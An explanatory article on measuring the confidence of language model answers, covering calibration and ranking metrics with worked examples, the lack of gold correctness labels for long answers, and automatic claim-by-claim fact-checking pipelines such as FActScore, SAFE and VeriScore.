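# Uncertainty estimation for long-form language model generations: why ground truth is missing and how researchers work around it

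## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be accurate?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving a piece of model-written text a confidence score, a number for how likely the text is to be correct. Uncertainty is the reverse of confidence. A language model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that continues a given text. Its false sentences read as fluently as its true ones, so a reader who cannot check everything needs another sign of where the errors are.

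Nobody can observe how much confidence a given sentence deserved. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of 159 papers, that uncertainty "has no ground truth". Researchers therefore compare a model's confidence score with something they can observe, which in 146 of the 159 papers is whether the output was correct. This is easy for a short factual question, because somebody already knows the answer, but hard for a long answer, meaning several sentences or more with many separate statements in them. The measures used for this comparison were built for short answers and are easiest to understand there.

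### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

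$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A confidence score based on these token probabilities takes little extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. But multiplying the probabilities gives longer outputs lower scores just because they are longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, multiply to about 0.35. Many methods therefore use an average instead of the product.

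Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by running the same prompt several times with random sampling and measuring how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a widely used score of this kind, groups the samples by meaning, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer, and then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. Sampling requires several generations per question, but it works on models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLUE*.

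A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage. Finally, a researcher can train a small predictor on the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Training usually requires past outputs that someone has already labeled right or wrong. Applying any of these sources of confidence to a single statement in a long answer requires additional steps.

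### Ten questions with known answers

A confidence score can be accurate in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the values are. A hypothetical test of ten questions shows how researchers measure each property.

| Question | Model's answer | Right? | Confidence |
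|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.98 |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | yes | 0.95 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | no | 0.92 |
| Author of *Emma* | Jane Austen | yes | 0.90 |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | yes | 0.85 |
| Largest moon of Saturn | Ganymede | no | 0.75 |
| Square root of 196 | 14 | yes | 0.70 |
| Year of the Battle of Hastings | 1067 | no | 0.65 |
| Composer of *The Planets* | Gustav Holst | yes | 0.40 |
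| Capital of Burkina Faso | Bamako | no | 0.30 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

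With five bins of width 0.2, the top bin holds five answers with an average confidence of 0.92, and four of them are right, a gap of 0.12. The next bin holds three answers averaging 0.70, and one is right, a gap of 0.37. The answers at 0.40 and 0.30 share a bin and average 0.35, and one is right, a gap of 0.15. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers, the gaps add up to an ECE of 0.20. This result depends a good deal on the bins, as the same ten answers give 0.14 with a single bin and 0.31 with ten. On a test this small, an ECE means little unless the binning is also reported, and even on large tests, bins with few answers add noise.

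The Brier score needs no bins. Write $s_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$, and $c_i$ for its correctness label, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The score is the mean squared difference between them, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

Tokyo, a correct answer given with 0.98 confidence, adds only 0.02 squared to the sum. Sydney, a wrong answer given with 0.92 confidence, adds 0.92 squared, or about 0.85, which is more than a third of the total. The average over the ten answers is 0.24.

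For ranking, the standard measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but there is an easier definition: the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr)$$

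Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Ranked by confidence, Tokyo and Au are above all four wrong answers. Austen and 1989 are above all but Sydney, the square root is above two, and Holst is above one. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why calibration and ranking come apart

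If a method gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 and six are right, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Liang and colleagues use the same case to warn against reporting ranking results as calibration, which they find papers often do. A method that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95 ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident.

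| Confidence score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten values in the test | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. In the table, the constant confidence has the same Brier score as the original scores, and the perfect ranker has the worst. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether poor calibration or poor ranking is responsible.

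The overconfident method has the less serious fault, because someone with enough labelled answers can correct it by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, as does any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The other fault can't be corrected this way, because rescaling cannot separate scores that are all the same. Rescaling can also harm the ranking if it doesn't fully preserve the order. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports that replacing scores with bin averages gave the lowest ECE of the methods compared but harmed ranking, presumably because every score in a bin ends up with the same value.

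Which property matters depends on how the confidence scores are used. A doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis against other evidence needs diagnoses scored 0.8 to be correct 80% of the time. If an editor has time to check five sentences, the scores only have to put the five most likely to be wrong at the top of the list.

Ranking also determines how well selective prediction works, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise declines. With a threshold of 0.85, the model in the test answers five questions and gets four right, compared with six out of ten when it answers everything. Excluding the remaining wrong answer, Sydney, requires a threshold above 0.92, which leaves only Tokyo and Au and loses four of the six right answers. Researchers often plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the answers given against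 the share of questions answered, and report the area under it.

At the AUROC values that current methods reach, screening out errors also discards many useful answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published figures, including an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. It estimates that the loss of useful answers falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no reported method reaches on knowledge-intensive questions. The paper also notes that calibration and ranking correlate only weakly for many confidence scores, so a well-calibrated model may still be poor at separating correct answers from errors.

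### Pooled and within-answer ranking

With ten short questions, there is only one way to pair right answers with wrong ones. Long answers each contain many statements, so researchers have to choose which statements to pair. Pooled AUROC compares every right statement with every wrong one across the whole dataset. Within-answer AUROC compares right and wrong statements only within the same answer, then averages over answers. It excludes answers whose statements are all right or all wrong, because they have no pairs to compare.

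AUROC can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed within each answer or pooled across answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two questions and ten responses to each. The arithmetic is the same for two biographies with ten statements each. Suppose the first biography is of a famous person and has nine true statements, and all ten statements get a confidence of 1. The second is of an obscure person and has one true statement, and all ten get a confidence of 0. Confidence is constant within each biography, so the within-answer AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the statements gives ten true and ten false ones, which form 100 true-false pairs. The true statement has the higher confidence in 81 pairs, the same confidence in 18 and the lower confidence in one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Despite this high value, the confidence scores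 can't help a reader find the one false statement in the first biography.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at reasoning problems, writes the relation as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose members come from the same group. In the biographies, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within part is 0.5, and the between part is 81/82, which gives 0.9, as before. $\lambda$ shrinks quickly as a dataset grows. With a hundred answers of similar length and accuracy, only about one pair in a hundred lies inside a single answer, so the pooled figure depends almost entirely on whether the score separates easy topics from hard ones.

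Scores on real models can also be better at one kind of comparison than the other. Zhou and colleagues measured the two separately for four scores built from token probabilities, using mathematics and science questions on five models. Every score on every model was better at separating questions by difficulty than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. On GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at the second task. The study scored whole responses with a single final answer rather than individual statements in a biography, so the size of the gap may differ for long answers, but the same mechanism applies.

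In the extreme case, a method that produces only one score per question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports that most of its baseline error detectors are of this kind. Of the three that score each response separately, HARP had a noticeably larger drop from pooled to within-question AUROC than the other two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another dataset, TyDiQA-GP, the two figures were close for all three, so the gap has to be measured each time. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within each group, and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

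The pooled figure is still valid, and it is relevant to someone choosing which of a thousand generated biographies to send to a fact-checker, because they need to know which are likely to be bad. To decide which sentence to delete from a single biography, an editor needs the within-answer figure.

Papers use the terms "macro-AUROC" and "micro-AUROC" inconsistently, so "pooled" and "within-answer" are safer. Amit and colleagues call the pooled figure macro-AUROC and the within-answer figure micro-AUROC, and credit the terms to Wang and colleagues. That earlier paper reports both, such as 0.871 macro and 0.795 micro on a dataset of long explanatory answers, but doesn't say explicitly which is pooled. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) uses the terms the other way round. Its macro figure weights each group equally, while the largest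 groups dominate its micro figure.

### The label inside every formula

Each of these measures requires the correctness label $c_i$. In the ECE, the accuracy of a bin is the average of its labels. The Brier score subtracts each label from the corresponding confidence. The AUROC uses the labels to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones before comparing their confidence scores, and the risk–coverage curve uses them to count errors. Without labels, a researcher can compute confidence scores but cannot measure how good they are.

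The label needs a source, such as the reference answer or evaluator used in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026). Even a reference answer requires a rule for deciding whether an output matches it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) counts an output as correct only if it and the reference answer logically imply each other. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) make this dependence explicit by writing the AUROC twice, once with the true label and once with the estimate from a matching rule or a judge. Only the second version can be computed, and it can differ substantially from the first. In the ten-question test, marking Sydney as correct would by itself raise the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, though an answer key for all ten questions makes that mistake avoidable.

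## Why do long answers have no gold labels?

Researchers call a correctness label "gold" if they trust it without further checking. They test confidence scores against correctness because nobody knows how confident the model should have been, even on short questions. For a long answer, nobody has a list of which statements are right, so researchers have no gold labels to test the scores against.

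### The right level of confidence is unknown even for short questions

In the ten-question test, the answer key shows that Sydney is wrong, but not how much confidence the model should have had in Sydney instead of 0.92. That would depend on what the model had learned about Australia, which nobody can observe directly. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the "judge problem", meaning that somebody would have to define how uncertain the model should be. A single result can't show whether the model's confidence was right, just as one rainy day can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so calibration tests average over many answers.

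Researchers can calculate exact probabilities only in worlds whose rules they wrote themselves, and nobody can write such rules for the real world that biographies and medical explanations describe. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds, about peer review, an AI system leaking secrets, and companies defaulting on debt. Each world has underlying factors with known probabilities and a fixed rule that turns them into a yes or a no. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the factors. Averaging over everything the memo leaves open gives the exact probability of a yes. For one memo about a submitted paper, the probability of acceptance is 0.86, so a model that reports 0.95 overestimates it by 0.09.

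*SpanUQ* (2026) reports that no existing benchmark had uncertainty labels for spans (short stretches of a long answer), and builds some from the model's own answers. It samples more answers to the same prompt, finds those that support or contradict a span, and uses the share that contradict it as the label. This label is also a stand-in, because it measures agreement among the model's answers. If a model repeats the same false birth year in every sample, the year gets an uncertainty label of zero.

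In their survey of 159 papers, Liang and colleagues divide the things that researchers test uncertainty against into four targets:

| Target | Question | What the label describes | Needs ground truth | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the output right? | The output | Yes | 146 |
| Grounding | Does the supplied source text support the output, and did the model use it? | The output and its source | Yes | 11 |
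| Underspecification | Is the question unanswerable, ambiguous or unlike the training data? | The question | Yes | 3 |
| Faithfulness | Do two signs of the same model's uncertainty agree? | The model's own signals | No | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 159 because some papers use several targets. Of the 146 papers that use correctness, 81 report only ranking measures, so calibration gets less testing than the size of this literature suggests. Faithfulness is the only target that needs no outside label, but it is an imperfect substitute for truth.

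### A biography with no answer key

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ingrid Tolle, an invented marine biologist, and a model writes:

> Ingrid Tolle was born in Bergen in 1931 and studied zoology in Oslo. In 1958 she joined a government laboratory, where she tracked the migration of herring. Her 1967 book on the subject sold remarkably well and is still the best introduction to it. Privately, she doubted much of her own work. Her papers are currently on display at the city museum in Bergen.

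Suppose also that Tolle was really born in 1934 and that the other facts about her life and career in the first three sentences are right.

An answer key for a prompt such as "tell me a biography" would have to cover every acceptable biography. Two equally good ones could start with different events and include different details. *UNCLE* (2025) points out that existing datasets use such prompts, for which almost any relevant detail is acceptable. Two models can then write about different things, which makes their uncertainty hard to compare. If one looks better calibrated, its answer may just contain easier facts.

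The text is also mostly true. Marking all of it wrong because of one wrong year throws away a useful answer, and marking it right hides the error. This problem occurs even in answers of a sentence or two. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2025) collected answers averaging about 25 tokens from four small models. About 60% of the answers in the final dataset contained an error, but on average only half of the pieces in those answers were false, so a single label per answer would have marked the other half wrong too.

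A single confidence score has a similar problem. Eight of the nine checkable details in the biography's first three sentences are right. If the model gives the biography a confidence of 0.89, the score may mean an 89% chance that everything is right, or that about 89% of the content is right. The score is almost perfect under the second meaning, but under the first, the model put high confidence in something false. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, remove the ambiguity by asking for a distribution, with a separate confidence for each level of correctness. But a reader still can't tell from the distribution that the birth year is wrong.

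So researchers label smaller pieces, usually claims, which are single statements that can be true or false by themselves. But a text does not come divided into claims, and its measured accuracy depends on how it is split. If a labeller judges the first sentence of the biography as a whole, it is false, and its accuracy is 0%. If the labeller splits it at the "and", one of the two parts is true, and the accuracy is 50%. If the labeller splits it into birthplace, birth year, subject and place of study, three of the four claims are true, and the accuracy is 75%.

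Published datasets also label different units. Of the seven that Dentan and colleagues compare, including their own, four label spans, two label claims and one labels entities such as names and dates. Labeling smaller units doesn't remove the ambiguity. If a model gives a wrong price of $1,699, the dollar sign and comma could also appear in the right price, so whether those tokens count as errors is a matter of convention. In an example from Amit and colleagues, the correct entry in a matrix is 135 and the model writes -130. Judging character by character would give partial credit for a wrong entry.

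### Statements that are neither true nor false on the evidence

The last three sentences of the biography are harder to label, even when split into smaller claims. "Sold remarkably well" gives no standard for comparison. "The best introduction" is an opinion. The claim that Tolle doubted her work is either true or false, but there may be no record to check it against. The display at the museum may end next month, so a label that is correct now could become wrong.

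Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how common such statements are. They collected 170 answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and had three professional annotators judge each of 1,913 claims. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1%, and neither supported nor refuted 29.2%. The remaining 9.1%, which includes only claims that all three annotators put in this category, were opinions, vague comparisons, hypotheticals or remarks by the model about itself.

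More than a third of the claims therefore have no true-or-false label. Failed searches explain almost none of this, since all but two claims had at least one candidate page and the average was more than nine. But the researchers only used web domains they considered accountable and left out PDF files, so a wider search might settle some of the 29.2%. The questions also came from disputed topics, and a biography of a well-documented person would probably have fewer undecidable claims.

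A correct label can also become wrong over time. The answers to 46% of the questions could change, for example if a company changes its policy or a regulator makes a decision. Niwa and colleagues therefore attach a date to each label. Their evidence that ambulances in Japan are free dates from February 2026, and a new fee would reverse the labels that depend on that evidence.

Many researchers first remove unclear claims. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model read each statement without its source. This step removed about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't show what "this" refers to. Of the 1,749 examples in the final collection, people still found 159 (9.1%) ambiguous even with the source document.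 Often the document gave incomplete information, or a phrase had two meanings. Other disputes were about rounding, such as whether 1000.3 in the document supports 1000 in the statement.

Removing unclear claims makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but changes what the test covers. Dentan and colleagues dropped the neutral label they had first allowed, because it caused most of the disagreements between annotators. They then kept only answers for which two language models agreed on every claim. Long answers were more likely to be removed, since one disputed claim was enough to exclude an answer. Based on the dataset's totals, the removed answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3. Readers most need confidence scores for long, debatable answers, but a score that does well on the remaining answers has had little testing on those.

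Labeling individual sentences also misses omissions. Suppose Tolle withdrew her most cited paper in 1974, and the biography doesn't mention the withdrawal. The omission would mislead readers, but the biography has no sentence to mark as false or assign low confidence. Counting omissions requires a list of the facts that should appear. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly measures the share of stated facts that are correct. A biography can get a perfect score on that measure while avoiding every difficult subject. The paper also notes that attempts to derive a list of expected facts from the prompt often fail because an open-ended prompt doesn't specify all the relevant facts.

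Chen and colleagues reject other researchers' conclusion that open-ended text has no ground truth, because it confuses variety in wording with variety in fact. A lawyer can argue a case in many ways, but each precedent cited either exists or doesn't. This argument works for Tolle's birth year and for the 62% of claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could decide, but not for judgments of quality, such as which introduction to herring migration is best.

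### Why labels can't be stored and reused

Once somebody has written down "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, anyone can use that answer to grade any model on the question. The labels for Tolle's biography apply only to the statements in that text. If the same model answers the prompt again, it may give the right birth year, drop the herring and add a claim about a research trip to Iceland. The old labels can be reused for claims that recur, but somebody has to check the Iceland claim from scratch. Niwa and colleagues had to verify every claim in their dataset this way, because fact-checkers hadn't published verdicts on statements from model answers.

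A new model therefore needs new labels, and a new version or sampling setting of an old model can need them too. The dataset by Niwa and colleagues appeared in October 2026, but its answers come from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The labels are still useful for testing fact-checkers, as the researchers intended. They can't show whether a current model's confidence in its own answers is accurate. A current model could rate each claim in the old answers, but that would test its judgement of another model's writing.

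Testing a new method can require new labelled data, even for an old model. Many confidence scores use the probabilities the model computed while writing, and Dentan and colleagues found that none of the six earlier datasets they compared included enough of these values. Developers often had to generate and label new answers to test a new method. *MUCH* includes values for 24 possible tokens at each step, so others can test new methods on the same labelled text from the dataset's four models.

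### What human labelling costs

The work required is a simple product:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{answers} \times \text{claims per answer} \times \text{annotators} \times \text{minutes per judgement}}{60}$$

Niwa and colleagues had annotators judge 1,952 claims, a few of which the researchers later removed. Three annotators judged each claim, at about three minutes per judgement, which took 294 hours in total. The work cost $14,632, or $7.50 per claim and about $86 per answer. At the same rates, labelling 1,000 answers with 11.3 claims each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, and cost $85,000. Comparing ten models on the same prompts would multiply both figures by ten.

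The time per judgement depends heavily on how much the annotator has to read:

| Study | Evidence given to the annotator | Time per judgement | One annotator, 11,300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | A Wikipedia page that answers the question | About 10 seconds | 32 hours |
| Niwa and colleagues | Up to ten web pages | About 3 minutes | 565 hours |
| Seo and colleagues | A source document, often long or technical | About 4 minutes | 753 hours |

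The fastest rate comes from pieces only a few words long, so a long answer would contain more of them. The slowest comes from 344 examples that Seo and colleagues selected because automatic checkers disagreed with the original label, and these were probably harder than average. Neither rate is a good estimate for an ordinary biography. The three-minute figure is closer, but it excludes the search for evidence, which software did before the annotators began.

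Labeling costs more in specialist subjects. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. At that rate and three minutes per claim, having one specialist check an answer with 11.3 claims would cost about $280. One opinion may not be enough, because human labels contain errors too.

### Why one reference text is not enough

Researchers can't easily grade every model's answer against one good expert-written biography of Tolle stored with the prompt, although doing so would be much cheaper. For short answers, they can require that the answer and the reference imply each other. Two accurate biographies almost never do, because each contains facts that the other leaves out.

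A looser comparison counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a common formula of this kind, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It then divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose the reference sentence is "She was born in Bergen in 1934". The false sentence "She was born in Bergen in 1931" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86. The true sentence "Bergen was her birthplace and 1934 her birth year" scores 0.25. According to Chen and colleagues, early work on semantic entropy used a threshold of 0.3 to decide whether an answer was correct. With that threshold, the false sentence would be marked correct and the true one incorrect.

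*LongRecall* (2025) describes two kinds of error that word matching makes when it compares long answers with a reference. It rejects synonyms, nicknames and alternative spellings, and it accepts text that shares many words with the reference but lacks an essential detail. A reference also can't be used to check true statements that its author didn't think to include. Word matching can also be biased in the same direction as the confidence score under test, which makes the score look better than it is.

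Having a language model judge each claim avoids the dependence on wording and is cheap. Dentan and colleagues paid about $50 for two automatic labels on each of 34,145 claims, or less than a fifth of a cent per claim.

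## How are the claims in a long answer labelled automatically?

Most automatic labellers follow a procedure called "decompose-then-verify". A language model splits the long answer into claims, software looks up evidence for each claim, and a language model acting as judge labels each claim according to whether the evidence supports it. Researchers use these labels in place of the missing ground truth when they compute the ECE or AUROC of a confidence score.

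### The procedure on one passage

The first three sentences of the invented biography are enough to show every step:

Ingrid Tolle was born in Bergen in 1931 and studied zoology in Oslo. In 1958 she joined a government laboratory, where she tracked the migration of herring. Her 1967 book on the subject sold very well and is still the best introduction to it.

A language model first splits the passage into short statements. If instructed to put one piece of information in each statement, it might produce eleven, with four from the first sentence, three from the second and four from the third.

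Some of these statements are unclear on their own. "She wrote a book on the subject" doesn't name the author or the subject, so a search for it would find nothing useful. The model rewrites it as "Ingrid Tolle wrote a book about herring migration", a step researchers call decontextualisation. It then drops the statements that nobody can check, in this case those about the book's sales and quality, leaving nine claims.

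A program now searches a knowledge source for each claim and keeps the most relevant passages. Suppose the source is an encyclopedia with a short article on Tolle that doesn't mention her studies. The judge reads each claim next to the passages and reaches one of three findings, which most labellers then reduce to two labels:

| Claim | In the article | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolle was born in Bergen | Born in Bergen | Supported | Supported |
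| Tolle was born in 1931 | Born in 1934 | Contradicted | Not supported |
| Tolle studied zoology | Nothing | Not enough evidence | Not supported |
| Tolle studied in Oslo | Nothing | Not enough evidence | Not supported |
| Tolle joined a government laboratory | The same | Supported | Supported |
| Tolle joined the laboratory in 1958 | The same | Supported | Supported |
| Tolle tracked herring migration there | The same | Supported | Supported |
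| Tolle wrote a book about herring migration | The same | Supported | Supported |
| Tolle's book appeared in 1967 | The same | Supported | Supported |

The two claims about her studies are true, but they get the same label as the wrong birth year. "Supported" is therefore a proxy for "true", and its accuracy depends on the evidence.

Judges that label claims from memory accept too many unsupported ones, though skipping the search would be cheaper. In *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 labelled human-annotated answers without search and accepted 42% of the unsupported claims.

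### How the procedure has changed since 2023

The procedure became popular through *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a system for checking biographies against Wikipedia. The paper found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so it labelled "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. Human annotators checked the first set for $4 per biography. In the automatic version, a language model splits the text, a retriever finds Wikipedia passages, and the judge receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". The label is whichever of the two words the judge gives the higher probability.

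FActScore assumes that it is always clear whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. *OpenFActScore*, a 2025 open-source version, restates all three.

Wei and colleagues extended the approach to other subjects in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, and LongFact, a set of 2,280 GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics. SAFE replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. A model first rewrites each claim to remove vague references such as "she", which a search engine can't resolve, and then checks whether the claim is relevant to the prompt.

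In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who built a competing system, reported that these additions caused problems. They found that SAFE still extracted opinions and trivia, such as "3.2 is a number". When they ran it on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of the 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

VeriScore extracts only checkable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "she" with a name during extraction. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and the judge reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Annotators compared VeriScore's list of claims with SAFE's 360 times and preferred SAFE's only 26 times. VeriScore also extracts few claims from fiction, 0.03 per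 sentence, compared with 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books.

Rewriting a claim can change what the judge is checking. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example from a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim "He began his wrestling career" is true, but the rewritten version added another wrestler's name as an alias, and the judge rejected it. Leaving a claim unchanged can also cause errors. A judge accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" because the claim alone didn't show that the text was about a different sitcom. DnDScore therefore gives the judge the short claim to label and the rewritten one as context.

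All this checking is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, report that VeriScore takes about 60 model calls and searches, and around 100 seconds, to label an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast because it searches for each sentence instead of each claim, then has a single small model read the answer with all the evidence and write out every claim and label in one pass. Its searches are vaguer, though, since a sentence like "In 1958 she joined a government laboratory" doesn't name Tolle. The model was also trained on labels that VeriScore produced, so it can repeat VeriScore's mistakes.

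Researchers still use the older procedures, often with newer judges. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) follows FActScore's steps, using the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each claim. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs four such procedures with GPT-5.4, one of which scores each claim from 0 to 1 instead of labelling it yes or no.

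*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) revises the procedure itself, splitting sentences only as an exception. A model lists the people, places, dates and other items in a sentence and notes which pairs the sentence directly connects. If every item is within three links of every other, the judge checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, it checks the pairs separately, and the system turns any that remain unsettled into new claims and searches again.

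In Tolle's first sentence, every detail links directly to her, so ElementCheck would probably give it a single label, "refuted". This avoids splitting the sentence badly, but the label no longer shows that the details about Bergen and Oslo are correct. On sentences that both systems covered, ElementCheck's two-way labels were about as accurate as VeriScore's. ElementCheck did better only when it also had to separate refuted claims from unresolved ones.

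*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps details together for the search but labels them separately. It stores a claim as a core statement of subject, relation and object, plus qualifiers such as a date or a condition. Tolle's birth becomes "Ingrid Tolle, was born in, Bergen" with the qualifier "time: 1931". The judge marks the part that is wrong, here the year, so the birthplace still counts as supported. VeriScore would reject the whole claim. TriQua's overall score is the share of supported parts, with repeated parts counted once.

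EAVer, published in September 2026, uses one trained model for the whole procedure. The model groups claims about the same person or event and labels a group from memory if it is confident about every claim in it. Otherwise it searches and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can reuse for later claims. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VeriFastScore and 106.9 for SAFE. Labelling from memory is a risk when the labels are used to test a model's confidence, because the labeller and the tested model may have learned the same popular misconception. The labeller could then mark the false claim as supported, and the tested model's confidence in it would look justified.

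### Precision, recall and missing facts

To grade a whole answer, researchers usually compute its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported. With $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$ in total,

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}$$

Six of the nine claims in the passage about Tolle are supported, so its precision is 0.67. Precision is the average of the labels, counting supported as 1 and not supported as 0.

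Precision doesn't count omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. An answer consisting only of "Ingrid Tolle was born in Bergen" would have a precision of 1. FActScore also averages only over the prompts that the model answers, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

A common remedy is F1 at K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted. It combines precision with a rough measure of recall, meaning how much of what belongs in the answer is there. The user picks a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as complete:

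$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is zero if no claim is supported. With $K = 12$, the passage has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.57. The one-line biography has a recall of 0.08, so its F1 is only 0.15 despite perfect precision.

F1 at K ignores how important each claim is. Adding the name of Tolle's favourite hotel would raise the score as much as mentioning that she withdrew her most cited paper. $K$ also depends on which models are tested, because Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims those models produce on a given kind of prompt, which was 11 for everyday chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison can therefore lower the recall of all the others.

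Papers compute it differently. *Only Say What You Know* counts only supported claims when taking the median. The recall formula in Rajendhran and colleagues' paper divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by $K$. That formula gives the passage about Tolle a recall of 0.75, and her wrong birth year counts towards it. Two F1 figures are comparable only if the papers use the same formula and the same value of $K$.

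*Beyond Precision* replaces the fixed number with a list of facts. A model extracts them from documents retrieved for the prompt and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. These ratings are combined into a weight $w_k$ for each fact, and recall is the weighted share of facts that the answer covers:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fact } k \text{ is covered}]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

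If the documents mention the withdrawn paper, omitting it now carries a larger penalty than omitting the hotel. Otherwise, the omission goes undetected.

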